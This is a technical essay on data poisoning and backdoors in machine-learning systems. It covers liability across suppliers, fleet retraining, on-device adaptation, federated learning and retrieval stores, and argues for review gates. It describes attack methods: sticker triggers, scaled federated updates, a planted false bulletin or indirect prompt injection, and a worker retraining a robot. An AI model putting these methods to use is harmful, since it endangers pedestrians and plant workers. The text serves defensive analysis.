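The simplest rule would make the integrator responsible for everything. The law already comes close to this for liability to the public, and the rule would still leave someone responsible when a publisher is anonymous or an image firm has gone bankrupt. Only the integrator can add a second sensor or test the whole system. But the brake supplier would then be responsible for the actions of people it has never met and can't supervise, and an image firm that bears none of the consequences has little reason to spend money on checks.

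Another rule would have each supplier warrant its own part. The image firm hires the annotators, so it can discipline them, and a warranty gives it a reason to. But a warranty is worth only as much as the firm can pay. Replacing the detector in a million cars at €100 each would cost €100 million, while a small labelling firm might go bankrupt after paying €2 million.

This also affects which checks the firm would choose to pay for. Having a second firm label 30,000 pictures takes about 500 hours, or €15,000 at €30 an hour. For a party facing the full €100 million loss, the check is worth paying for if its chance of preventing the loss is above about 1 in 6,700. For a firm that can lose only €2 million, the chance has to be above about 1 in 130. Nobody knows the real chance, but it has to be about fifty times higher to justify the check for the firm than for the party facing the full loss.

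Warranties also fail when the harm comes from a combination of causes and neither company has breached its warranty, as when the poisoned pictures fall within the agreed error rate and the test set comes from the same delivery.

The remaining option is to give each check to the party that can do it best. The image firm would arrange the double labelling, the cloud company would keep the access logs, and the brake supplier would search the finished model for backdoors. But each party may then assume that another is covering whatever is missing, and a single missed check is enough for an attacker.

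These rules work better together than alone. The integrator should answer to the public for the whole detector, because only it can make the car safe when a supplier fails. Its contracts should assign each check to the party best placed to do it, and the brake supplier should pay for any that the image firm has too little reason to fund. The contracts should require evidence, such as logs and the results of double labelling, rather than a promise that the data are clean, which the image firm can't know either. Where no party can supply the evidence, as with the anonymous publisher, the brake supplier should use a network with a known history or build a braking system that is safe without that evidence.

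## Where development ends: field data, retraining and online learning

The contracts between these companies mostly describe a detector that somebody finishes, approves and delivers. But a car's cameras keep filming after the sale, and the images are valuable because a million cars film far more pedestrians than an image firm could photograph. If the brake supplier trains the next version on these images, anyone who can walk in front of a car can add to the training data. A stranger who does this to plant a backdoor is either tampering with the development of the next detector or attacking a product in use.

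Whether poisoning counts as a development fault or an operational attack determines who has to act. The brake supplier handles a development fault through its dataset checks and sign-off, while whoever monitors the cars and responds to incidents handles an operational attack. The resulting failure can be systematic in either case, because the standards' definitions also cover causes that arise in operation.

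### Four systems that learn or read after release

In fleet retraining, a car saves a picture whenever its radar detects an object that the camera missed, and uploads the picture overnight. The brake supplier's staff label the pictures, add them to the training set and send every car a new detector each quarter.

A machine with on-device adaptation changes its own parameters. Suppose a factory robot stops whenever its camera detects a person, and workers can press a "false alarm" button to restart it. Each night it trains on that day's false alarms. A worker with a grudge hangs a yellow jacket on a post in view of the camera, and his colleagues press the button thirty times a day. After twenty working days the robot has trained on 600 examples of a yellow jacket that isn't a person, and it may no longer stop for a person wearing one. The effect would be the same if a cleaner had hung the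 jacket there for convenience.

In federated learning, many devices train the same model on their own data and send a server only the changes to the parameters, called updates. The server averages them:

new parameters = old parameters + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Here u₁ to uₙ are the updates from n cars. The pictures never leave the cars, which protects the privacy of the people shown but prevents the brake supplier from checking the pictures.

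A retrieval system may never change its parameters. Suppose fitters in a chemical plant use a language model to find out how to isolate a pump before they open it. For each question, a search program finds the relevant pages in a store of manuals, suppliers' bulletins and notes on earlier jobs, and the model generates its answer from them. Some systems also save their own notes, usually called memory, for later use. A contractor with permission to upload files adds a bulletin stating that valve 12 needs no lock.

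### How the taxonomies draw the line

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) separates attacks by stage. Poisoning happens in the training stage, when an attacker controls some of the data, labels, parameters or code. In the deployment stage, attackers alter the trained model's inputs to mislead it (evasion) or try to extract private information. This division fits the yellow-sticker detector well enough, but the robot trains every night and works every day, so its training continues throughout deployment.

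Even an ordinary backdoor attack spans more than one stage. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. The bribed annotator leaves out the bounding boxes years before the sale, and someone must later bring the sticker to the kerb to trigger the backdoor.

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 sets a different boundary. Its definition of data poisoning covers the data used to train the model and also "poisoning of data used during inference" (running the finished model) or retrieval. Under this definition, the false bulletin in the plant's store is data poisoning, although no parameter has changed. However, the scope clause ties data poisoning to the training dataset, so a provider could argue that the measures against data poisoning don't apply to the store.

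The definition may also be wider than its drafters intended. The draft counts sensor data as inference data, so a sticker that somebody deliberately puts in front of a camera would be poisoned data, and so would any other input meant to mislead a model. The draft already has a separate class for such inputs, model evasion, with its own measures.

The classification also depends on the bulletin's wording. If the bulletin contains an instruction to omit the lock from the model's answer, the draft calls this indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in documents, web content or other material that the system later reads. If it only states, falsely, that valve 12 vents itself, it contains no instruction, and only the definition of data poisoning fits. NIST also treats poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate classes for generative AI. The fitter gets the same dangerous advice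 in both cases, and a plant that guards only against hidden instructions will miss the false statement.

### Before or after release

The simplest criterion is the release date, which separates development from operation. Dates are easy to prove, and much of the law uses them. For example, the draft's definition of testing data, taken from the EU AI Act, refers to evaluation before a system reaches the market or enters service.

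A detector that receives quarterly updates has many release dates. Suppose the car goes on sale in March, an attacker stages scenes for its cameras in May, and the retrained detector reaches the cars in September. The attack came after the first release but before the release of the retrained version. It would be wrong to count the first sale as the end of development, because the supplier could then treat everything it learns from the road as an operational matter and skip the dataset checks for every later version.

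Avižienis and colleagues avoid this by counting faults introduced during maintenance as development faults, even though the system is already in service. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* likewise includes continuous validation and retraining-related activities in the AI system life cycle. One can therefore apply the calendar to each version separately. This works for fleet retraining, and for federated learning if the server's operator issues numbered versions. It doesn't work for the robot, which has a new version every morning that nobody released, or for the plant's language model, whose behaviour changes with every upload while its version number stays the same.

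### Where the data came from

Another possible criterion is where the data came from. Data from the supplier's own premises and its contractors would then belong to development, and data from the open road or the public would belong to operation. This distinction is useful for deciding how much to trust a picture, because the image firm, unlike a passer-by, has a contract and a reputation to lose.

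The origin of training data is of limited use for deciding what kind of fault results. Developers often train from the start on pictures from the open web, and an outsider can poison those, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired domains. Few people would call that an operational attack, because the product doesn't exist yet. A picture may also be tampered with somewhere other than where it came from. For example, a picture from the fleet can show a real street scene, and a bribed annotator in the supplier's own office can then leave out a bounding box.

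Data can also change category. According to the engineering company LHP, ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes training, validation and test data from production data, which a system processes in operation, and from field monitoring data. A picture is production data when the detector uses it to decide whether to brake, and becomes training data if somebody later selects it for training. Its origin is the same, but it can now change the detector's parameters.

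### Whether anybody can refuse the change

The third criterion is whether a review gate separates the data from the parameters in service. A review gate is a point at which a named person can reject a fixed version of the model before any product uses it. Poison that gets through such a gate is a development fault, regardless of the date or the source of the data. If outside data change the parameters directly, the poisoning is an attack on a system in operation.

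The safety documents offer some support for this. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 discusses dynamic reconfiguration, a technique from IEC 61508-3, and distinguishes a robot that changes its own weights through individual learning from regular updates, which are "process managed". The difference matters for safety because, as the introduction explains, continuous improvement gradually moves the function away from the behaviour that engineers tested, which undermines verification and validation.

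Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, on measures during operation, covers regular re-evaluation of the safety argument, the collection of field data (clause 14.7) and the evaluation of risks found in the field. Clause 14.8.3 then deals with re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, so here too approval comes after retraining and before the cars receive the retrained model.

The gate criterion must also count a missing gate as a development fault. Otherwise, a company that builds no gate could say that its product was only attacked, and so be judged more favourably than a careful competitor. Leaving out the gate is a design decision. The robot's maker chose to let a button on the factory floor retrain a function that protects people, and that choice is a development fault even if nobody ever abuses the button. The worker's jacket is then an operational attack that exploits the fault.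 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, from 2016, fits the same description, although it was not a safety-related system.

The criterion needs a small change to cover retrieval. The gate must cover anything that outsiders can alter and that lastingly affects the system's behaviour, including the document store and the memory. A gate for parameters alone cannot stop the false bulletin, because the parameters never change. If an engineer approves each bulletin before the search program can find it, a false one that gets through is a fault in a controlled change. If contractors can upload bulletins directly, a false one is an operational attack.

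The table applies the three criteria to the four systems:

| System | Calendar, version by version | Origin of the data | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet retraining | Development fault | Operational attack | Development fault |
| On-device adaptation | No clear answer, since nobody releases the new versions | Operational attack | Operational attack, made possible by a design fault |
| Federated learning | Development fault if the operator issues versions | Operational attack | Development fault if somebody can refuse the averaged model |
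| Retrieval and memory | Operational attack | Depends on who wrote the document | Depends on whether somebody approves the document first |

The gate is the best of the three because it identifies a person who could have stopped the change. The origin of the data is still worth recording because it determines how strict that person should be.

### Who has to act

A brake supplier that retrains on pictures uploaded by the fleet has to treat them as data that no supplier agreement covers. TR 5469 (clause 9.3.3) includes a check that the training and test data are free of malicious changes, and states that this entails reviewing the credibility of the source or of the collection process. The supplier can record which car took each picture and limit how many it accepts from one car or one street, so that an attacker needs many cars or many places.

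The rule for choosing which pictures to label needs particular care. Suppose the fleet uploads ten million pictures and the staff can label 100,000. If they choose at random, they will pick about two of an attacker's 200 staged scenes. If they choose the pictures the detector was least certain about, which is the sensible choice, they might pick nearly all 200. Attackers' material does collect among uncertain cases. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector sent images it was uncertain about to human analysts, and among 4,600 of these, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, mostly made by simple means such as cropping or blurring. The attackers wanted to fool the detector, not retrain it, but a company that retrained on its uncertain cases would have added their images to its training data.

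Careful human labelling makes many of these pictures useful to the supplier. If an annotator draws a box around a woman with a yellow sticker, training on the picture teaches the detector to find her. But if the supplier saves money by letting the detector in service draw the boxes, the woman gets no box, and the new detector learns the backdoor from the old one. Training on such labels could also undo an earlier repair of the kind that Min and colleagues tested.

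On-device adaptation leaves the supplier with less to do after the sale, so the robot's maker has to do more beforehand. According to clause 8.2 of TR 5469, systems that change their own behaviour can deviate from their initial specification, are difficult to validate, and need very careful consideration before use in safety-relevant roles. Clause 8.4.2.2 adds the practical problems of knowing when it is safe to install an update and detecting one that has failed. The maker could let the robot adapt only functions that can't hurt anyone, such as how it grips a part, and keep the person detector fixed. It could also let the robot propose a new detector that an engineer installs after testing, which turns on-device adaptation into ordinary retraining.

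For federated learning, the duty falls on whoever runs the server. Data poisoning can affect any kind of learning, but NIST finds model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks. In federated learning, the reason is that the server averages the updates it receives. With 1,000 cars in a round, an honest car's update counts for a thousandth of the result. An attacker who controls one car can multiply its update by 1,000, which moves the average by the full size of the original update.

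The server can shrink any update above a size limit so that one car can move the average only slightly. But an attacker who controls ten of the 1,000 cars still supplies 1% of the updates in every round. If the other cars never encounter his trigger, their updates may do little to cancel his, as may have happened with the rare trigger phrase in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Some operators encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which protects drivers' privacy but also hides which car sent an abnormal update.

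In that case the operator cannot recheck a suspect car's pictures, as the image firm can recheck those a dishonest annotator labelled. It can at least log which cars took part in each round and keep every earlier version of the model, so that it can return to one from before the suspected cars joined. Doing so also discards every legitimate improvement made since then.

The plant that uses the language model, which the draft would call the deployer, controls its own document store, so it has to decide who may add to it. The supplier knows how the search program ranks documents and whether the model gives more weight to a recent bulletin than to an old manual. The supplier should therefore state in its instructions which kinds of document the store may hold and which questions, such as how to isolate a pump, the system should answer only from approved manuals. An OECD summary lists the security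 of AI agents as a further part of the NIST taxonomy. Agents take actions as well as answering questions, and one that can open valves needs stricter limits on what it reads than a system that only advises.

### What a re-approval gate can and cannot stop

A release gate catches changes that show up in ordinary use. A new detector that misses more pedestrians in all conditions fails its tests, and the first tester to talk to a chatbot like Tay would have noticed its offensive language. A gate also freezes a single version identified by its hash, gives the supplier an approved version to return to, and allows time for someone to report a dishonest annotator.

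Repeated approval doesn't reveal a dormant backdoor, for the same reasons that tests before the first release don't, and it has some weaknesses of its own.

Retraining can gradually make a detector worse even if every update passes its acceptance test. Suppose the supplier accepts a new version if its miss rate is at most 0.2 percentage points worse than that of the version in service. A detector that starts with a miss rate of 5% can then reach SMIRK's limit of 7% in ten quarterly updates. The supplier should therefore also compare every version with the first one it approved, and do so separately for groups such as children or wheelchair users, because an average can hide a higher miss rate for them.

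Another weakness is that the tests may change along with the detector. Clause 9.5 of TR 5469 recommends using reported incidents to extend the set of test scenarios. This is good practice, and after one accident involving a yellow sticker, every later test would include the sticker. But if the supplier also updates its test pictures from the fleet's uploads, an attacker can influence both what the detector learns and how the supplier judges it. Some test pictures should come from a source that never contributes to training, and the supplier should keep an older test set unchanged.

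Freezing the data at the gate can also preserve poison that would otherwise have been removed, a weakness Carlini and colleagues found in Wikipedia's snapshots. A plant whose system reads a live document store receives every correction and every false entry immediately. A plant that approves a copy each month avoids most brief tampering, but keeps any false entry it does copy for a month. The monthly copy is still safer for isolating pumps, provided that urgent corrections can reach it by a separate route with its own approval.

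The main drawback of holding updates for approval is delay. Streets change, and according to clause 9.2.5 of TR 5469, a model performs worse as the world moves away from the conditions of its training data, so refusing all updates is no solution. If a new version misses half as many pedestrians as the old one, a three-month approval delay means three months at twice the achievable miss rate. Suppliers will therefore be tempted to create a faster process with fewer checks for urgent improvements. That process should be reserved for returning to an earlier approved version or adding a rule such as the radar limit, which engineers can review in an afternoon. New parameters should always go through the full checks.

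The gate can be stronger for documents than for parameters because a person can read a document before approving it. If the plant receives 40 bulletins a week and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes ten hours, and she has a fair chance of noticing that a bulletin leaves out the lock on valve 12. Memory is much harder to review. A system that saves a note after every conversation may write thousands a week, and a visitor's remark on Monday can turn up in an answer to a fitter on Friday, when nobody remembers who said it. Each note should therefore carry the name of the person it came from, and the system shouldn't use notes when it answers questions about isolating equipment.
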